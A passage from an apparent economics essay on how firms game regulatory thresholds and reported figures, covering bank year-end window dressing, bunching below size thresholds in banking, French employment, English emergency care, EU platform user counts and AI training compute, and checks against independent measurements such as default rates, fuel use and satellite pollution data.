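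Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, repeated the exercise for 18 large banks in the euro area's banking union and found smaller gaps. Official scores averaged 4 points below the estimates for the first three quarters across all 18 banks, and 7 points below for the eight that were G-SIBs. The largest gap was 38 points.

### Separating the rule from the season

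A fall in December could have causes other than the surcharge. Clients trade less over the holidays, and some prefer to hold cash at the end of the year. Bank levies and contributions to the EU fund for winding up failed banks also depend on year-end figures. Banks also tidy their derivative books by cancelling contracts that offset one another, which is known as compression. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that several of these factors could contribute.

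Naylor and colleagues used confidential quarterly figures from the Basel Committee for 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, covering 2010 to mid-2022 and about 97 per cent of global derivatives. The figures include several years before the surcharge began to take effect in 2016. They divided the banks by how much they stood to gain. Fifteen had typically scored within 40 points below a threshold, where a little growth could push them into a higher band. The other 55 were above a threshold or far from one.

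They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed:

effect = change among banks just below a threshold − change among the others

Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5 per cent at year-end. Afterwards the larger group made similar cuts, while the 15 banks' cuts grew to more than 20 per cent in 2019 and were still close to 15 per cent in 2020 and 2021. The effect averaged 9 percentage points over the whole period, or 8 after adjusting for each bank's size, type of business, capital and country.

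The subtraction removes any seasonal lull that affects every bank equally, as well as any that affects one group more, provided the difference is the same before and after 2016. The method still assumes that the two groups would have continued to move alike without the surcharge, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe banks after 2016 without the surcharge, so researchers look at whether the groups moved alike beforehand. In this case, no yearly gap between 2011 and 2015 was statistically distinguishable from zero. Any other explanation would have to involve something that started at about the same time as the surcharge and mainly affected the banks just below a threshold. New rules on derivatives might fit the timing, but it is hard to see why they would have mainly affected those banks.

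The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, and 8 per cent of that is about €28 trillion. Naylor and colleagues round this to €30 trillion, or about 5 per cent of the global total. They attribute roughly half of the whole year-end contraction to the G-SIB rule.

The exact amount is less certain than this suggests, because the paper's main formula, as printed, counts the year-end dip twice. It adds the fall from September to December to the rise from December to March, then divides by the average of September and March. A bank with €100 billion in September, €90 billion in December and €100 billion in March would come out at 20 per cent, though its book was only 10 per cent smaller at year-end. If the formula was applied as printed, the €30 trillion would need to be halved. But the researchers also tried measures that count the dip once. Comparing December with September alone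 gave an effect of 6 percentage points, and comparing it with the average of the year's first three quarters gave 8, which implies roughly €21 trillion to €28 trillion. In a later summary, Naylor and colleagues give a range of 3 to 5 per cent of global activity, which fits these figures.

The result also depends on how "just below" is defined. The researchers chose the 40-point range after seeing on a chart where the largest contractions occurred, which makes a strong result more likely. Narrowing the range to 30 points raised the effect to 12 percentage points. The effect fell to 4 percentage points with a range from 25 points below a threshold to 25 above it, and to zero with a range from 20 below to 15 above. The researchers' explanation is that a bank just above a threshold expects supervisors to move it back up if it drops below, so it doesn't shrink its balance sheet.

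Another possible explanation is that distance was measured using official scores, which already include any window dressing. A bank that would naturally score 235 but gets itself down to 225 every December appears in the data just below the threshold. Such banks should end up there under the simple model of a notch, but the grouping then partly depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. I don't think this undoes the result, because a bank that shrank for unrelated reasons could land anywhere in a band, with no tendency to stop just under its upper edge.

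The gap between the groups was statistically significant in each year from 2017 to 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021. One reason may be that the groups stayed fixed while banks' positions relative to the thresholds changed. Sixteen of the 70 banks were just below a threshold at the end of 2017, but only seven were at the end of 2021.

The evidence for repo is weaker. The estimated effect was larger, at 13 percentage points, but only marginally significant, and not significant among the larger banks alone. In the raw data, the comparison group cut repo by more. Quarterly figures are probably too coarse to measure the effect on repo, because banks also cut it at the end of September and March, the dates used here as the normal level.

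In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different approach. They followed large international banks from several jurisdictions over eight years and found that G-SIBs cut their exposures at year-end, then increased them in the new year, by about twice as much as other banks. Their earlier summary, *How the design of own funds requirements can influence banks' behaviour* (2024), lists total assets, debt securities, derivatives, Level 3 assets and securities held for trading or sale among the exposures they studied. The pattern was strongest for G-SIBs that already had a high surcharge or were close to a higher or a lower one. This finding doesn't fit well with the idea that banks just above a threshold don't try to get below it, and the two studies don't resolve the question.

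### Repo and the leverage ratio

The G-SIB surcharge depends on one date a year, but repo also falls in March, June and September. The likely reason is a second rule, the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total exposures without adjusting for risk. When a bank borrows cash through repo, the cash adds to its assets while the security it pledged stays on its books, so its exposures grow and its ratio falls. A bank with €40 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposures has a ratio of 4 per cent. If it lets €50 billion of repo expire and returns the cash, its ratio rises to 4.2 per cent. The bank can borrow the money again a few days later.

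Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, used individual transactions to track the repo volumes of 36 large euro-area banks day by day between September 2016 and June 2021. Volumes fell by about 12.5 per cent, or €66 billion, before the end of an ordinary quarter, and by up to 25 per cent, or €132 billion, before the end of the year.

Daily data also show that banks began to cut repos of each length at about the point where a new loan would still be outstanding on the reporting date and so worsen the bank's ratio. Two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before the date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days.

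Repo rates fell, which suggests that banks wanted less cash. If lenders had withdrawn, banks would have had to compete for the remaining cash and rates should have risen. The cuts were also larger at banks with low leverage ratios, and larger still at G-SIBs, especially at year-end. Banks with low risk-weighted capital ratios did not cut more than others. This makes sense because cash has a risk weight of zero, so extra repo leaves the risk-weighted ratio unchanged.

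Differences in regulation also let researchers test whether the reporting method affects how much banks shrink. Some jurisdictions require banks to calculate the leverage ratio from an average of daily positions, while EU banks could use the position on the last day of the quarter. A bank that reports a daily average gains almost nothing by shrinking for two days out of 90. Naylor and colleagues cite a study by Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren, which found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than other banks did. Naylor and colleagues also cite Munyan's estimate that non-US banks removed an average of $170 billion from the US repo market at quarter-ends.

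This comparison is persuasive because both groups have the same calendar. European banks may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the averaging rule, but general differences in business style would not easily explain a gap that appears only in the last days of a quarter.

The G-SIB rule seems to add to the effect in December. According to Naylor and colleagues, Bassi and colleagues found that in the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a band threshold cut the repos that would count towards their scores but maintained those that would not. G-SIBs further from a threshold maintained both kinds. Each group had only three banks, so this is supporting evidence at most.

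### Effects on markets and on other banks

Torstensson and Welz report that average repo rates drop by 1.5 to 2 percentage points at year-end. An investor that lends €100 million for a week at a rate two points below normal loses about €38,000 in interest. Banks begin to cut back six or seven days before year-end, and volumes take more than ten days to recover. A shock in those weeks would hit a market in which large banks had already pulled back. Central banks also worry that erratic rates interfere with monetary policy.

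Naylor and colleagues conclude that total derivatives activity fell. If the derivatives had just moved to other banks, with little effect on the market as a whole, the 55 banks in the comparison group should have made smaller year-end cuts after 2016, but they didn't.

Window dressing also raises the scores of banks that do nothing, because every score is a share of a total. Suppose that other banks' window dressing lowers all the sample totals by 5 per cent. A bank that leaves its own business unchanged and would have scored 220 now scores

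220 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 232

and moves up a band. It must find extra capital equal to 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets because its rivals shrank for a few days. The banks most exposed to this are those that mainly take deposits and lend to households and companies, since they cannot suspend their business in late December as easily as a trading bank can run down its repo.

Torstensson and Welz point out that this gives banks a defensive reason to join in. A bank that expects its rivals to shrink may have to shrink too just to keep its score unchanged, so the incentive to game grows as more banks do it.

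### The industry's objection

Banks dispute much of this evidence, and they had an incentive to, since regulators were proposing more frequent and more expensive reporting. In June 2024 three trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Basel Committee that its proposal against window dressing did not rest on robust evidence. According to GFMA, they also argued that relative scoring makes window dressing unlikely, and noted that Naylor and colleagues had only quarterly data. The Committee published its final amendments in October 2026 (Basel Committee 2026).

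The most detailed argument that banks are not managing their year-end G-SIB scores comes from the Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight American G-SIBs. It compared how their scores changed between the third and fourth quarters of each year from 2018 to 2023 with changes at other large American banks, which are too far below the G-SIB threshold to have a reason to manage their scores. In both groups, scores rose at some banks and fell at others, with no obvious difference between the groups. The Forum suggests that tax planning, year-end accounting and the renewal of customer contracts could explain the changes instead.

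This is partly right, because the Forum measured changes in per cent and comparisons in points can mislead. In Garcia and colleagues' data, the average G-SIB scored 274 and the average for other banks was 16, so if both fell by the same percentage, the G-SIB would lose about 17 times as many points. Torstensson and Welz found that euro-area G-SIBs and other banks reduced their scores by similar percentages. A simple gap between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that the surcharge caused the difference.

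The threshold-based design doesn't depend on that gap, because it compares banks near a threshold with banks that are not, and 13 of the 55 banks in the comparison group were G-SIBs. Pooling all G-SIBs, as the Forum did, can hide the effect it was looking for. If three of eight banks were just below a threshold and cut an indicator by an extra 8 per cent, the average extra cut across all eight would be only 3 per cent, which ordinary quarterly movements could easily obscure. Rising scores at some G-SIBs are also consistent with such cuts, since a bank in the middle of a band has little to gain from lowering its score.

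Naylor and colleagues found that the banks that contracted most tended to finish with some room to spare below the threshold. One would expect this from banks that were aiming to get below it but could not know their scores in advance, because scoring is relative. Quarterly data probably understate the problem, because banks also shrink in September and March. A holiday lull cannot explain why repo falls at the end of June.

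Naylor and colleagues attribute half of the contraction in derivatives to the surcharge, and seasonal forces and other year-end rules may well account for much of the rest. The cause hardly matters to a supervisor who only wants an accurate score, since a balance sheet that shrinks because clients are on holiday misrepresents the rest of the year just as badly as one shrunk to lower the surcharge. But the cause matters a great deal for predicting what banks would do if the thresholds moved.

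## Clustering of firms just below regulatory thresholds

Researchers can detect window dressing because they have data on the same bank for several dates. For many rules they have only one figure per firm per year, so they compare firms with one another instead. Without a rule, there should be about as many firms just above a given size as just below it. If a rule raises costs for firms above that size, the notch model predicts that firms will bunch just below it.

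### How economists measure bunching

Researchers cannot observe how firms would be distributed without the rule, so they estimate it from firms too far from the threshold to have a reason to respond. Economists first used the method to study taxes, as Kleven explains in *Bunching* (2016), and it spread as governments gave researchers access to more administrative records.

The researcher counts the firms in narrow size bins, sets aside the bins near the threshold, and fits a smooth curve through the rest. The curve gives an expected count for each bin that was set aside. Suppose a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees, and the counts look like this.

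| Employees | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the curve | 106 | 104 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Actual firms | 106 | 124 | 162 | 55 | 73 | 86 | 94 |
| Difference | 0 | +20 | +60 | −45 | −25 | −10 | 0 |

There are 80 more firms than expected at 48 and 49 employees, and 80 fewer between 50 and 52. Researchers often use this balance to decide how many bins to set aside. They pick the lower edge by eye, where the counts begin to deviate from the curve, and extend the upper edge until the number of missing firms equals the number of extra ones. This assumes that every missing firm moved below the threshold, but some may have closed or never opened.

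Standard versions of the method can also overestimate bunching. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that they detected it too often in simulations based on household incomes and overstated it among charities. Following the same firms over several years reduces the problem.

As in the notch example, bunching shows that firms responded but not how. Some of the 80 firms may have stopped hiring, some may have moved staff to a sister company, and others may have reported 49 employees while employing more.

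### American banks below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis, applied stricter rules to banks above certain sizes. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, set up a risk committee with independent directors, report to a new consumer protection agency and keep the fees it charged shops for debit card payments under a cap. A bank with more than $50 billion also faced tougher capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan for its possible failure.

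*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) examines American banks from 2001 to 2019. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 1.09 banks with assets of $10 billion to $11 billion for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42. A preference for round numbers cannot explain the change, because the paper found no similar excess of banks just below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rule applied.

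They also used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that stays small to avoid a rule gives up some profit, so the largest reduction that banks are willing to make reveals how much they would pay to escape. For small costs, their formula is close to

largest proportional reduction ≈ √(2 × cost as a share of profit)

which is the same square root as in the notch model. They estimated that crossing $10 billion cost a bank 0.41 per cent of its annual profit. The formula gives a reduction of about 9 per cent, so a bank that would naturally have had a little under $11 billion stayed below $10 billion. The extra cost of crossing $50 billion was 0.11 per cent. Industry surveys had put the cost of the Act much higher, at 1.8 per cent of profits in one case and 9.9 per cent in another.

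The low estimate depends on how banks got below the threshold. The model assumes they gave up profitable business. If they could move assets off their books cheaply for a few days, the same bunching would imply an even smaller cost. Temporary shrinking would have worked for some rules and not others, because regulators measured size differently. The cap on debit card fees depended on assets at the end of the calendar year, while the stress-test rule used an average over four quarters. The main estimates pool quarter-end figures and don't separate temporary shrinking from giving up business.

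Some banks do seem to have limited their actual growth, not just adjusted what they reported. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and total loans more slowly. But stopping at $9.8 billion instead of growing to $10.2 billion barely reduces the risk that the regulator cares about, and may even increase it, because the bank avoids the extra supervision, including stress tests.

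After Congress relaxed many of these rules in 2018, the estimated cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half, and the cost of crossing $50 billion almost disappeared. However, Alvero and colleagues had only about a year of data from after the change. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, where the cap on card fees still applied.

That cap also gives financial technology companies a reason to care about a bank's size. According to ICLE (2026), an American research centre critical of such thresholds, these companies offer accounts through partner banks below $10 billion, which can still charge the higher card fees. The business as a whole can keep growing as long as no single partner crosses the threshold. The threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, and it now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80 when Congress passed the law.

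### French firms below 50 employees

In France, a firm with 50 employees had to organise elections for a works council, set up a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. Tax records show a sharp peak in the number of firms with 48 and 49 employees, followed by a lasting drop. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen treated this as a sign that firms were staying small. Using data for 2002 to 2007, they estimated that the regulation cost less than 1 per cent of GDP if wages could adjust freely, and more than 5 per cent if wages could not fall.

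Employers supply the headcount in those tax records themselves. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) compared it with the social security declarations that employers make for each worker. These are much harder to falsify, since a missing worker could lose pension rights. When the economists recalculated each firm's headcount from these declarations, using the tax form's definition and dates, the peak at 49 disappeared.

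The declared and rebuilt numbers often differed for innocent reasons. Even among firms far from the threshold, only 10 to 20 per cent declared exactly the rebuilt number, and about half declared fewer. But close to 50 employees, the share declaring fewer rose to about 70 per cent. Firms were also unusually likely to leave out exactly as many employees as it took to declare 49: one when they had 50, two when they had 51, and so on. This pattern was weaker but still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

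One objection is that the rebuilt figures might be the faulty ones. If the peak at 49 were real, random errors in the social security data could have spread it out and hidden it. But such errors would go both ways, so some firms that really had 49 employees would appear in the rebuilt data with 48 and seem to have declared one too many. Askenazy and colleagues looked for a spike in such firms and found none.

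Firms could avoid works council elections by under-declaring their headcount to the tax authorities, even though that headcount did not legally determine the obligation. The obligation depended on full-time-equivalent staff over a longer period, which is complicated to calculate and which neither workers nor unions could check, so people seem to have relied on the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 per cent to 60 per cent when declared size reached 50, but did not jump when reconstructed full-time-equivalent size reached 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time-equivalent employees had filed no election report. Tax authorities had little reason to check the headcount, since it generally didn't affect the tax a firm owed, and firms faced no real penalty for declaring a false figure.

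The threshold may still have affected hiring, and Askenazy and colleagues conclude only that earlier estimates of its cost may be too high. Economists had used the peak to measure how much growth the law prevented, but much of the peak came from firms that had grown without reporting it. American bank assets are probably harder to misstate, because banks report their finances in detail to their own regulators. The French case is a better guide to rules in which the regulated firm supplies a number that nobody checks.

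### England's four-hour target

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target the government lowered to 95 per cent in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, more than twice what it earned from the average emergency patient.

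Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. A very large number of patients left just before the four-hour target. The economists grouped waiting times into ten-minute bins and fitted a curve to those outside the range of 180 to 400 minutes. They estimated that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours.

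Staff might have achieved this by recording false times. If they had, some final digits would probably have appeared more often than others. Gruber and colleagues checked for this and estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of records were wrong. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid the fines, which would be odd if the records had been easy to change.

Doctors did change their decisions, however. To measure this, the researchers had to separate two reasons why patients leaving just before four hours might differ from what one would otherwise expect. Suppose that 100 patients would have left in that period anyway, with 30 per cent admitted to a ward, and that the target brings forward another 50, of whom 45 per cent would have been admitted in any case. The mixture alone produces an admission rate of

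(100 × 30% + 50 × 45%) ÷ 150 = 35%

If the actual rate is 40 per cent, the remaining five points come from doctors admitting patients whom they would otherwise have sent home.

The real data showed a significant increase of this kind. The extra patients received no detectable additional treatment on the ward, and the researchers describe these admissions as placeholders that let hospitals meet the target. The admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 per cent.

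Among the patients affected by the target, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent. Deaths within a year fell by 3 per cent, partly because more patients die over a longer period whatever happens in the emergency department. So a hospital could admit some patients needlessly to meet the time limit and still help its patients by seeing them sooner.

The mortality result depends on which patients staff hurried through. If they chose the healthiest of those who would have stayed past four hours, mortality among patients leaving before the deadline would be low even if the target had saved nobody. Gruber and colleagues found little difference between these patients and others in characteristics the target could not have changed, such as age. This makes the result more credible, but doctors can see signs of illness that hospital records don't capture.

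Shorter waits are the most likely reason for the fall in deaths. The effect on mortality and the reduction in waiting both varied with the severity of patients' illness. The effect on mortality did not vary with ward crowding, although crowding strongly affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers describe this comparison as strongly suggestive but not causal. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) cites separate research on the full set of English records, which found that admitted patients were more likely to die after waits much longer than four hours.

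Results from other countries are mixed. Open Forum reports that a study of 16 Australian hospitals found less overcrowding under a four-hour rule but reached no firm conclusion about deaths. The Health Research Council of New Zealand describes a less strict target under which admission rates hardly changed. Hospitals there moved patients through faster and opened short-stay units for observing patients. These units may improve care, or they may mainly give patients somewhere to wait once their time no longer counts toward the target.

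The English study also leaves out the target's longer-term effects. It estimates what would happen if the four-hour incentive ended but staffing, equipment and computer systems stayed the same. Hospitals had changed all of these after the target took effect, and no systematic waiting-time data exist from before then.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population. The company must then assess and reduce the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

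Companies declare their own user numbers under the Digital Services Act. In August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that all three services had declared enough users to face additional rules, with which they must comply by January 2027. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports counts of 159.1 million for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, and notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the methods used to produce them.

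A count can depend heavily on who qualifies as a user. The Commission designated the online fashion shop Zalando in 2023 on the basis of more than 83 million users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, because the law covers only the part of its site where other companies sell goods. It based this estimate on the value of those companies' sales. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission could count all of them. Some products had a single page regardless of the seller, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size.

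The ruling means a company cannot benefit from failing to measure something. It also gives companies a reason to redesign their sites or tracking to separate the users who count from those who don't. Zalando had complained that the Commission's method lacked clarity, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Table.Media's *DSA* (2025) reported that Zalando planned to appeal.

Zalando's case is an unresolved dispute about a definition, and it doesn't show that platforms hold their counts below 45 million. The list of designated services can't show that either, because it omits services just under the threshold. The pornography site XNXX is listed with exactly 45 million users, but that is enough to qualify, so the figure is more likely to be rounded than an attempt to avoid designation. Platforms can also leave the list, as Stripchat did when the Commission ended its designation in May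 2025. When a platform's count falls below the threshold, the platform may have lost users or changed how it counts them, and a researcher would need its traffic records to find out which.

### Training compute thresholds

Some AI rules depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More training computation has generally produced more capable models, so regulators use it as an indicator of potential danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked it in January 2025.

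Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways a developer might stay below a compute threshold while still producing a more capable model. Their legal analysis covers the rules as they stood at the end of 2024.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on specialised data | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
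| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to help train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20–76% less training compute |
| More inference | Lets the finished model compute for longer on each task | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute in use |

Suppose a developer wants a model that would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch, five times the EU threshold. It already has a smaller model that took 8 × 10²⁴. By using that model as a teacher, it might train the new one with only 5 × 10²⁴. Each model would then be below the threshold, although their combined total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the Act nor the American order made clear whether the teacher's computation counts. They recommend that regulators allow for savings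 of up to tenfold when they assess reused models.

Shifting work from training to inference, the computation a model performs while in use, is harder to address. The threshold applies to training, and a developer cannot know at that stage how much computation its customers will later use. Training computation may therefore become a less accurate measure of capability even if nobody is trying to avoid the rule.

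Pistillo and Villalobos present these techniques as potential loopholes, not as things developers have done to escape regulation. A developer's use of one wouldn't prove that it was trying to avoid the threshold, because most leading models involve some fine-tuning and developers have good commercial reasons to save computation whether or not a threshold exists. As with the year-end fall in bank activity, the evidence would have to separate the effect of the rule from other causes of the same behavior.

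Detecting such clustering with a bunching study would be difficult at present. Only around 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, too few to fit a reliable curve. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, so their developers are likely to quickly move well past a fixed threshold. If the notch model is right, any bunching would come from smaller developers whose models would otherwise fall slightly above the threshold.

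Those developers would also be reporting their own figures, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them. A cluster of models just below 10²⁵ would therefore be as ambiguous as the French peak at 49 employees. Ansari considers billing records from cloud providers usable for monitoring now. They could serve as a second source, as social security data did in France, but they would miss developers that train models in their own data centres.

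## Reported figures compared with independent measurements

Bunching alone can't show whether a response is real or cosmetic, but a second measurement often can, as social security records did for French headcounts. Suppose the sound readings at the town's bars fall by six decibels after the council introduces its licence rule. The response was real if a microphone in a resident's bedroom, unknown to the bar owners, also records a fall of six decibels, and cosmetic if the bedroom is as loud as before.

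The second measure can be inexact, but its error must not change along with the incentive. A microphone that always reads three decibels too low still measures the change correctly, and random errors largely cancel out over many bedrooms. If residents installed double glazing in the month the rule took effect, however, bedrooms would become quieter whatever the bars did, and the comparison would fail. It also fails if bar owners can influence the second measure and have a reason to.

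The two figures may also differ because they measure slightly different things, so researchers check whether the gap is wider where firms had more to gain.

| Field | Figure the regulator uses | Second measure | Where the incentive differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual defaults | Loans whose estimates did or did not affect capital |
| Bank trading | Bank's estimate of a very bad day's loss | Actual daily losses | Banks with less or more capital |
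| Cars | Laboratory fuel test | Fuel that drivers bought | Before and after EU emission targets |
| Air quality | Monitors on the ground | Satellite images | Days with and without monitoring |
| Nursing homes | Self-reported staffing, inspections | Payroll records | Days near to and far from an inspection |

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed. For each business borrower, the bank estimated the probability of default within the next year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed for the loan.

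Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with what happened to the borrowers, using German records from 2008 to 2012 on 45 banks that had adopted the new approach. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, so the banks moved their loans over in stages. During the transition, each bank reported estimates for both groups of loans, but only the estimates for loans already moved determined its capital.

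| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Loans that banks rated as safer defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the risk. If the regulator had used actual default rates, the capital requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76 per cent) higher.

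The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, so the economists also looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, one whose estimate affected its capital and one whose estimate didn't. Both banks were predicting the same event, since a firm that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. If the bank whose capital was unaffected put a firm's chance of default at 1 per cent, the other bank would typically have reported between 0.71 and 0.78 per cent. An unexpected recession cannot explain this difference, because both forecasts were for the same firm in the same year. The order in which supervisors approved the banks' models cannot easily explain it either, because they approved the better models first.

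Banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach. The errors were concentrated in new lending. Among loans whose estimates affected capital, default rates exceeded the estimates by more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for those issued in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possible reason is that banks had less incentive to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower that don't appear in its accounts. This would not require anyone to falsify data, and it is close to Goodhart's original observation.

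In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which leaves banks less to estimate. Banks can still shrink their balance sheets before the reporting date, however.

Regulators can check a bank's reported trading risk faster, because the bank learns its trading profit or loss every day. They base capital for trading on value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, so a bank that reports a low figure needs less capital. If its losses exceed the figure on five or more days in a year, its supervisor can raise the requirement, by up to a third if the count reaches ten.

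Actual losses are hard to manipulate, but they are a noisy test. Suppose a bank reports a value at risk 12 per cent below the true one. If daily results are independent and follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed the reported figure about five times in a 250-day year instead of two or three. The bank would still have more than a 40 per cent chance of staying below five and avoiding the penalty. A bank that reported the true figure would have about an 11 per cent chance of incurring it.

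Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, applied this test to large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Accurate figures should produce an average of 0.63 breaches per quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

Comparing banks within the same quarter is more informative, because the crisis surprised everyone. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. Banks short of capital have the most to gain from reporting a low risk figure, because raising new capital is expensive for them. But a bad model could produce the same pattern if it caused losses that used up capital and then kept underestimating risk.

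Begley and colleagues used the threshold of five breaches to distinguish the two. A bank just below the threshold has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank just above it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below. Banks with five breaches probably do have slightly worse models than banks with four, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

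### Fuel tests and driving on the road

In 2007 the EU announced that the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars would have to fall to 130 grams per kilometre. According to the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases, manufacturers had a lot of leeway to influence the results of the official laboratory test.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compares the official ratings with fuel use on the road. The economists calculated road use from drivers' repeated visits to the pump, and the appendix separates differences between vehicles from differences between drivers and between visits. Some gap is normal because people don't drive as the test prescribes, but the gap grew after the policy began, and 2014 models used over 50 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test, according to the economists' research brief for the Cato Institute.

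By one estimate, about 65 per cent of the apparent improvement in cars' fuel consumption since the policy began was false. If a car's rating improved from 6 litres per 100 kilometres to 5, its owner would have saved only about 0.35 litres over that distance. Drivers' habits could explain the gap only if they had become steadily worse over the same years.

In the researchers' simulations, buyers usually gained from the gaming, including those who believed the ratings, because cheaper compliance lowered prices. These gains don't account for the harm to the climate. The brief values the missing emission reductions from 2010 to 2014 at $1.2 billion a year, or about 30 million tons of carbon dioxide at the assumed $40 per ton.

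Volkswagen illegally installed software in diesel cars that recognised the conditions of an official test and reduced polluting emissions while the test was running. Only measurements under other conditions could reveal this. A more precise laboratory instrument would not have helped, because the cars really were cleaner during the test. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites the scandal as an example of what polluters can do when they can anticipate monitoring.

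### Air pollution on days without monitoring

The US Clean Air Act requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Running a filter-based monitor costs about $41,000 a year for daily measurement and $21,000 for measurement every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites use the six-day schedule. It publishes the dates a year ahead, which makes monitoring easy to anticipate.

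Zou used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these sites on every day of the cycle. The satellite measures particles in the whole column of air above an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, at about 10:30 in the morning. This is a rough substitute for a 24-hour reading at ground level, but there is no reason to expect its errors, the weather or traffic to follow a six-day cycle. The monitored day falls on each day of the week once every six weeks, so weekly traffic patterns should average out.

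The air contained 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was not detectable at sites with daily monitoring, and it disappeared where the monitor had been retired. It rose above 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit and was almost zero when the county's air had recently been clean.

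The evidence suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days without polluting more on other days, so part of the recorded fall in pollution was real. If a county's air is 1.6 per cent cleaner on the one day in six that is monitored and unchanged on the other five, its average pollution falls by about 0.27 per cent, while the monitor records a fall of 1.6 per cent.

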